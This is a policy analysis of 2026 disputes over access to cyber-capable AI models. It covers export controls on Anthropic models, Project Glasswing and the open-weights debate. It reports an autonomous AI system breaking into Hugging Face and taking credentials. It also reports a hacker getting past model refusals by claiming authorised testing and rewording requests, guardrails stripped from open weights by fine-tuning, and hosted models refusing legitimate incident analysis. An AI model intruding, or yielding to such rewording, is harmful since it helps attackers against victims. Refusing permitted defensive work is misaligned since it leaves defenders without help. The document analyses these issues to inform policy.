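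Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read Amazon's report before the order because Anthropic had asked for her opinion. She believed no other outside expert had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the behaviour in the report was ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at defence. Her account agrees with Anthropic's later tests. But Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same output to find flaws, so defensive work of this kind can still be harmful.

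The order stopped attackers from trying to break Fable 5's safeguards while the model was offline, so Moussouris's further claim that it did nothing to impede attackers goes too far. In July she wrote that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers who distil American models, although they carried on with GPT-5.5 and others.

### What the 18 days cost

Some of the harm is well established. Customers lost a product they had started to build into their software. Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the company's best models, and Rozenshtein warned that they might include researchers needed to repair the safeguard. Theo Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that staff at the UK AI Security Institute also counted as foreign nationals under the order, so the people who had just found weaknesses in Fable 5 could no longer work on them with Anthropic.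 An order meant to deal with weak safeguards therefore got in the way of improving them, which was a direct conflict within a single aim.

The more serious charge is that the order let criminals or foreign states break into computers that defenders would otherwise have secured. There are arguments for this but no known cases. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the order would give companies less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, which helped draft the open letter, adds that attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster and that independent programmers rely on AI to keep up.

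The strongest evidence of how Mythos can help defenders predates the order. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. Losing such a productive tool for eighteen days could matter, but a delayed repair causes harm only if an attacker finds the flaw first, and nobody can tell yet how often that happened. There is also no known case of the order preventing an attack.

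### Why allies wanted alternatives

The order applied to Britain and Japan as fully as to China. Officials reportedly did not intend to exempt America's G7 allies, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few AI models to the weaknesses that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council said in its note *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the risk of an American kill switch was no longer hypothetical.

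These are only statements, and governments had made similar ones before. The largest decision since the order came on 30 July, when the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports up to €10 billion in public funding and at least €20 billion in expected private money. The order cannot have been the main cause, because Abecassis and colleagues were already listing planned European sites of this kind in 2025. The EU was also preparing a wider package to reduce its dependence on American technology, and German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the order reinforced Brussels's existing view of the United States as unreliable.

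The gigafactories would not quickly free Europe from American control. If seven sites shared €30 billion equally, each would get a little over €4 billion, roughly a quarter of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster of 2028 to cost. The sites would probably need Nvidia chips, which the US government can also restrict.

Adopting Chinese models is faster than building European ones. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators told the administration that its unpredictable approach gave companies a reason to adopt open-weight Chinese models. They also said that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise reflects investors' expectations, and other news may have contributed to it. The senators name no customer that switched because of the order, and ASPI reports that American firms were already adopting Chinese models because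 they cost less.

So far, the order seems to have strengthened existing plans. It could still have a considerable effect on the risk aims if more orders follow. Every country that builds its own frontier model adds another developer to the race and another party that would have to consent to an agreement. No later order could take an open-weight model away from customers who had switched to one. Talent could also spread. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would go home. But more suppliers would reduce the concentration of power that concerned Carney.

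An exemption for allies would have reduced the damage. A few days after the order, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models. But officials' worry about the South Korean company shows why Washington might not want to exempt whole countries. Part of this conflict comes from the aims themselves, because an ally has some reason to prepare for being cut off as long as the US government keeps the power to do it.

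### A narrower order

The harm to defenders was easier to avoid. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 already went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. The department could have suspended Fable 5 until Anthropic repaired the safeguards, left Mythos 5 with its existing users, and dealt separately with any partner it had doubts about. This would have closed the reported gap just as quickly.

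Nationality was also a poor test of who might misuse the model. It excluded a Canadian who maintained widely used software but not an American criminal. Peter Swire, a law and security scholar who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Scientific American that the administration had wanted to block everyone and used export controls because they were the legal tool available. If so, it needed a domestic law on unsafe releases. Anthropic says it supports such a power if the process is transparent and based on technical facts, and the five senators want Congress to write such a law. Until Congress does, the department may have little except private letters to use when it is worried about a model.

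### The terms of withdrawal, and who was left off the list

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. The company had trained a new misuse classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

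Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris calls this "friendly fire" and expects other American companies to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid a similar order. That prediction is hard to check. The disruption to Fable's users is more certain and will last longer than the shutdown did. It may also outweigh the classifier's benefit, because an attacker can get the blocked output from another model.

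Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, to assign staff and computing power to their tests, and to tell them about serious bypasses. These commitments should make surprises rarer, but they would not have prevented this one if, as Reuters' source said, the government approved Fable 5 before its release. The two sides lacked a shared measure of how serious a bypass has to be before anyone withdraws a model.

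Anthropic is drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability because eight other models could do the same. The scale would have given Lutnick and Amodei something definite to argue about. But the companies writing it lose money when a score is high, so the government would need its own experts to check the scores.

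The approved list dates from the partial return of Mythos 5. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. This was a clear improvement on the nationality test, because a French engineer at an approved company could now do the same work as an American colleague. According to The State of AI, Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to bring back the licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls stayed in force for every organisation he had not approved.

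The list excluded foreign governments and companies, including Glasswing partners that had used Mythos 5 before the order. Access still depended on the list after the order was withdrawn and the list was no longer legally required. On 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners, some of them American.

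Small organisations were also missing from the list. Moussouris expects that most will never qualify for Mythos, which leaves them with Fable 5, a model that refuses more often. Many of the independent programmers who maintain open-source software are in the same position, although companies on the list run their code. Swire makes a similar point about foreign banks, whose failure would hurt the American banks that deal with them every day. A list of trusted American institutions protects their own systems first, and attackers can still reach them through a supplier or partner that has only the weaker tool.

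## Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. This was more than two months before the Commerce Department listed the American institutions that could use Mythos 5, a later model. Anthropic wanted the organisations to repair important software before criminals or hostile states had a similar model. The regulated object is access, and the aim is to prevent misuse. But the programme also lets one company decide who may use the best available tool to search for flaws, and those it leaves out depend on others to make repairs in time.

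### The case for a head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

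Whoever finds a software flaw first can repair it or exploit it. Once defenders have repaired a flaw, an attacker who later gets an equally good model will not find it in the updated software, so even a temporary head start can bring permanent protection. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have repaired both.

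In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

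### Measuring the preparation window

The preparation window is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor its users or cut them off, so defenders want to finish their repairs before then.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the window in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts per model at each task. A novice with a technical background could solve the easiest, while eight were for experts with at least ten years' experience. The second used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across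 about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
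| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier.

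AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has many of them and only a few ranges. The ranges also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than measured. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the weaker model.

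The measurement's most important limit is that it compares open-weight models with closed models that predate Mythos Preview. AISI considers Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and it does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

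Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, came closer to being that model than GLM-5.2 did, but fell short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

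But Kimi K3 did complete the simulated attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, so an open-weight model completed one of them a little over three months later. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. The two institutes did not say how many months Kimi K3 lags behind. Based on their figures, the window looks short for attacks on small, weakly defended networks and longer for the hardest work.

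### What the partners found, and what Anthropic's own scan found

Anthropic reports on two separate searches, which critics have sometimes confused. The partners examine their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects and tells their maintainers what it finds.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. In a later survey, partners reported 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, over 33,000 of them high or critical. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, only some partners took part in the survey, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had repaired.

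Outsiders cannot check these totals, but public records suggest a large rise in the number of flaws found. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs* (CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), counted about 1,300 high or critical flaws that notable organisations made public in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other AI models probably found some of these flaws.

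By 22 May, Anthropic's own scan had covered more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

The later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they are not comparable with 75 out of 530. Coopersmith (2026) preserves the equivalent numbers for May in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November numbers come from the current dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

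| Anthropic's open-source scan, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

### Repairs set against the window

According to Anthropic, high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to repair on average, well within a four-month window. But that average presumably covers only repaired flaws, and most of the reported flaws remain unrepaired.

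Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of known repairs grew by 532, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would make 400 to 700 repairs in a window of 4 to 7 months. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known repair. Repairing them at the same rate would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

Some of those reports are wrong, so the backlog is smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of the 34 reports he examined (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). If the same share of all the unchecked reports were false, about 2,650 real flaws would still be waiting, which is more than two years of work. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce,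 but it would have to be missing most repairs for the backlog to fit into seven months.

Giving more people the model would not necessarily speed up repairs. Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 reports a month over the same period, more than six times the number of repairs. If twice as many people searched the same projects, maintainers might receive 1,300 reports a month and still make about 100 repairs. They would also have to read more duplicates and false alarms, which could leave less time for repairs. By May, several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

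Wider access helps more when the people who find a flaw can also repair it. In three weeks, companies using Claude Security, a scanning product then based on a publicly available model, repaired over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference from open-source repairs is largely because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write repairs, but someone still has to check that each repair works and breaks nothing else.

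The backlog is also a danger. The outside firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the real ones because it lacks the capacity. Until maintainers fix these flaws, Anthropic holds details that would be extremely useful to a thief. Even after a fix is released, users who have not installed it remain at risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and then attack them. Capable models make this faster.

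### Doubts about the figures

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that he found "something fishy about the data". He thought it odd that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust the company without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but gave no evidence. AISI's results make a large advance in cyber ability hard to dismiss.

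Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. By convention, researchers usually wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing its details, and in May many of the reports were still within that period. To let outsiders check its claims later, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a finding's details that doesn't reveal them but would no longer match if Anthropic changed them. The ledger answers part of Schneier's complaint about the open-source scan. His objection is strongest for the partners' much larger totals, because nothing similar exists for them.

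Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger most closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 entries marked as fixed in November, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 for the same month, though repairs are slow by either count. The ledger withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the gap, but Anthropic should reconcile the two numbers.

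VulnCheck also attributes a rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, to the delay, reasoning that other people found and fixed the same flaws first. This looks like a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck has better grounds for questioning Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, because that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits repairs that partners make in their own software, so the count of 629 repairs doesn't cover the whole programme.

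These numbers don't measure how many attacks Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

### Those who had to wait

The partners' repairs do protect outsiders. Anyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's repairs, including people in countries with no Glasswing member. A small hospital gets the same protection for the Microsoft products it uses, but not for a patient-records system that a local firm wrote for it, because nobody in the programme has a reason to examine that system.

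Anthropic's preference for software whose failure could affect 100 million people makes sense when the company can supervise only a few users, but this preference also favours large companies and countries. The power grid of a country with five million people could never reach that number, although its failure would be a disaster there.

Defenders who get access later have less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models matched Mythos Preview after seven months, in early November, the first partners would have had seven months to prepare, and those admitted in June about five. A small company that applied for Mythos-class access when Anthropic widened it on 6 October would have had one month at most. If the lag were four months, open-weight models would have caught up about two months before the company could apply.

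The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that the "little guy" loses under selective access. It thinks wide access would favour defenders, because a bank can scan its own source code continuously while an attacker has to work from outside. This argument works well for banks, which have private code and paid staff to repair it. But open-source code is public, so an attacker with the same model could scan it as easily as its volunteer maintainers could, and would need only one of the thousands of flaws they had not yet repaired.

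R Street also says that restricting Mythos keeps little from attackers. It cites a test by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair, in which all eight models, including a small and very cheap one, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos had found. But Aisle had given the models the relevant code, which made the flaw much easier to find than it would be in a whole operating system. The test shows that attackers can do part of the work with open-weight models, which defenders can also use.

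In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at Aisle, says the best reason for restricting access is to slow the growth in the number of people who can carry out sophisticated attacks, since the most capable states already can. But she also says that large organisations can make up for a missing tool by hiring people. Small companies and public bodies often can't, so restrictions may widen the security gap between them and large organisations.

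Foreign governments depend on Anthropic's choices too. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access, but The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the terms were apparently still under negotiation. Either way, a public agency responsible for 27 countries needed a private American company's consent. The Decoder also notes that Anthropic could profit by selling protection against the kind of model it warns about.

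Glasswing concentrates power more than a general release would, but less than if Anthropic had kept the model to itself. Part of the conflict comes from the aims themselves, because any rule that keeps attackers out requires someone to decide who counts as a defender, though that need not be the company that sells the model. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do such work.

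### Other ways to choose users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber selects applicants more by who they are than by how many people depend on their software. Individuals and companies, including small security firms, can apply without waiting for an invitation, and those that pass OpenAI's checks get models with fewer restrictions on security work. But OpenAI can learn little about an applicant's intentions from an identity check, and it still reserved its most permissive tools for a narrower group. According to R Street, many of the vetted defenders who first received GPT-5.5-Cyber were also on Anthropic's list.

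In October, Anthropic moved in the same direction by merging Glasswing with its own verification programme. Todd describes the new programme's three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. It is open to hospitals and utilities of any size, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access is for organisations that test networks by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access is for those that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

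Anthropic tested the tiers on 50 attempts at complex attacks. The safeguards for Defense Access blocked 46. Those for Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. A volunteer can therefore get help with repairs without getting a tool that readily carries out attacks. But some legitimate tests of whether a flaw is dangerous will probably also fail, and users must let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse.

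A rule can also regulate the model's output. Since August, companies with Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive descriptions of the flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model for anything else, such as an exploit. This lets many more defenders benefit without direct access to the model. It works less well for open-source code, because an attacker could upload a copy, claim to own it and receive a list of its flaws. Anthropic says it has measures against abuse, but ownership of public code is hard to check.

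None of these schemes supplies people to review and release repairs. In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million for securing open-source software, partly to automate repairs, but the funding is in Claude credits. Volunteers may also soon have less time to fix flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027. A large company might respond by repairing its software sooner, but a volunteer with dozens of unread reports might not manage to, and attackers could then read about the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

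## The Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute over open weights

Defenders can use an open-weight model without a developer's approval. Hugging Face, which hosts such models for download, did so in July 2026 after an AI system broke into its computers and commercial models refused to help it investigate. Eight days after Hugging Face published its account, the technology industry urged the US government not to restrict open weights, partly on the grounds that defenders need them. Restrictions are meant to prevent misuse and spread, but they could also take a tool away from people fighting misuse and leave everyone more dependent on the few companies that sell closed models.

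### The attack logs that hosted models refused to read

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), an autonomous AI system entered several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. The system accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys programs use to identify themselves. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

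The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to work out their order, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and the team said such work would usually take days. Neither the attack data nor the credentials left Hugging Face.

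On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder had been a combination of its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced refusals.

The incident shows that guardrails on hosted models can block legitimate defensive work when it is urgent. Hugging Face did not name the models it tried first or say how many requests failed, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this happens. A ban on all open weights would have removed the team's fallback. A ban on Chinese models alone would have removed GLM-5.2 but left American open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120B, and there is no public test of whether one of those could have done the job. Without any model, the team would presumably have needed days to do the work, a delay that matters most while an intruder is still inside.

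Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although its business depends on open weights and it had a commercial interest in drawing a stronger conclusion.

Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, argues that restrictions may at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. He says the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, "succeeded in defusing the danger". This overstates the model's role, because the team used it to analyse the logs after a separate monitoring system had raised the alarm. The incident is also poor evidence that guardrails fail to stop attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced them on the models that attacked.

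*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case that is better evidence of that. A hacker with little skill used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models he was carrying out an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the context. In these two cases, the guardrails blocked an honest company but failed to stop a hacker who lied, because they were applied to the wording of requests without information about who had sent them.

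### Whether verified access would have served as well

A developer can verify users' identities in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, after the intrusion, so Hugging Face would probably have qualified earlier. With that access, it might have analysed the logs with a stronger model than GLM-5.2, and OpenAI could have kept its guardrails in place for everyone else. Verified access therefore looks at least as good as open weights as a remedy for the blocked requests alone.

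It has other drawbacks in an emergency. A company that has not enrolled may lose hours applying while an intruder is at work. The company also has to send its logs, including credentials that may still be valid, to another firm. In this case that firm could have been OpenAI, whose models had caused the intrusion. The developer or its government can also withdraw access, as the June export order on the two Claude models had just shown. A team that already has the weights on its own machines avoids all these problems.

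However, running a large model takes hardware and skilled staff. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small firm without an expensive server could do anything similar. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines would be enough for GLM-5.2, but even that is a lot to keep ready for an attack that may never come. Verified access is probably more practical for most small organisations. Those that can afford it could keep an open-weight model in reserve, but only if some developer has published a capable one.

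### The July letters

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on the day Hugging Face published its disclosure. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Chinese model nearly matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost and set off the industry's campaign for open weights. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models.

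*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options that officials had explored, including limits on government purchases and public warnings about security. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also studied putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have stopped Americans from using their technology without a licence. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

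On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models, keep customers from getting locked in to one supplier, and stop a few providers from controlling a critical technology. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but said prohibition was the wrong response.

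Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of citing safety concerns to protect its business. Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open ones.

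Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

The two sides disagreed about whether a government should ever be able to stop a developer from publishing a model, though neither was asking for a ban. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release, which would mean little unless failing them could block a release. The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" but did not say in their letter when restrictions would no longer be premature.

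### Broad access and the defence of software

The claim that broad access favours defenders depends partly on the premise that attackers will get capable models whatever the rules are. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from them "an unwinnable battle". He is right about models that are already public. But open-weight models were some months behind the best closed models in 2026, and even a restriction that only delays attackers can be useful.

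Another premise is that a model helps the defender of a system at least as much as its attacker. Williamson quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who says the first steps in exploiting a network and defending it "look exactly the same" and expects AI to help defenders more in the end. Defenders also have an advantage when their code is private, as the R Street Institute argued about banks. But an attacker and a defender who start with the same search can have very different chances of success, because the attacker may need only one flaw while the defender has to find every flaw that matters.

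Defenders must also be able to act on what they find before attackers do. Software has a great advantage here, because one programmer can write a repair and send it to millions of users. But too few people are available to make repairs, as the backlog from Anthropic's open-source scan shows.

The last premise is that access has to be broad. Almost every organisation has computers to defend, and no developer can vet anywhere near that many organisations. Hugging Face's experience suggests that even a well-known technology company can be missing from the list of vetted organisations when it needs help.

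For software, these premises hold fairly well over the long run. Each repair removes a flaw for good, so software should become more secure if defenders keep working and do not add new flaws just as fast. The premises hold less well in the first months after a large advance, when a new model can find thousands of flaws that nobody has had time to fix. This is a reason to give defenders a head start before publishing powerful models, rather than publishing them at once or withholding them indefinitely.

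### The same premises in biology

Biology is Amodei's main counterexample. He worries that a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

Models already know a great deal of biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often outperformed human experts. But making a weapon takes more than knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two American reports on the danger. The RAND Corporation warned that general-purpose models were fast approaching expert level in biology, while the National Academies, which looked mainly at specialised design tools, was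 less alarmed. Both found that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise. Models have improved a lot since then, so that finding is less reassuring now.

The premise about speed fails most clearly. In January 2020, scientists designed a vaccine against the new coronavirus within days of seeing its genome. American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, and vaccinating most adults in rich countries took much of the next year. AI could shorten the design stage, but that was already the quickest part, and the rest of the time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution. If an outbreak began with 100 infections and doubled every week, about 100 million people would have been infected after 20 weeks, long before a vaccine produced at that pace was ready.

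A successful biological defence is also less lasting than a software repair, because a vaccine works against one pathogen and perhaps its close relatives, and an attacker can choose another. Broad access is less necessary too, because the people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks work in a limited number of laboratories, companies and public agencies, which developers or governments could vet far more easily than they could vet everyone who runs a computer.

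The main argument on the other side is that an attacker has to make something physical. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop even an attacker with perfect instructions. Screening would work less well if Amodei is right that widely available materials are enough. He presents his fear as a question for testing before release. Tests can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but not how soon a government could vaccinate its people. The experience of 2020 and 2021 is a better guide to vaccination speed, and it supports him.

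The same weights usually contain both cybersecurity and virology abilities, so a developer that publishes a model to help security teams usually publishes the virology abilities too. Researchers are trying to separate the two, for example by "machine unlearning", which erases chosen knowledge from a trained model. Critics object that such methods damage useful abilities or that attackers can reverse their effects. Amodei mentions newer work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks might make open weights safer. If one of these methods proves reliable, developers could publish a model that is strong in cybersecurity and weak in virology, which would remove much of the conflict.

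### Why released weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in one evening because only Anthropic had the weights. Özcan and colleagues write that there is "no undo button" for open weights. Once a developer has published them, anyone can copy the file and pass it on.

Safeguards built into the model do not solve this. A user who has the weights can, with little money or skill, train the model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. In their later article, Özcan and colleagues found thousands of model versions on Hugging Face with guardrails deliberately removed. Hundreds of these came from gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested with unusual care. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to a new task. Licence terms are also weak protection against misuse. Chinese researchers allegedly used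 Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

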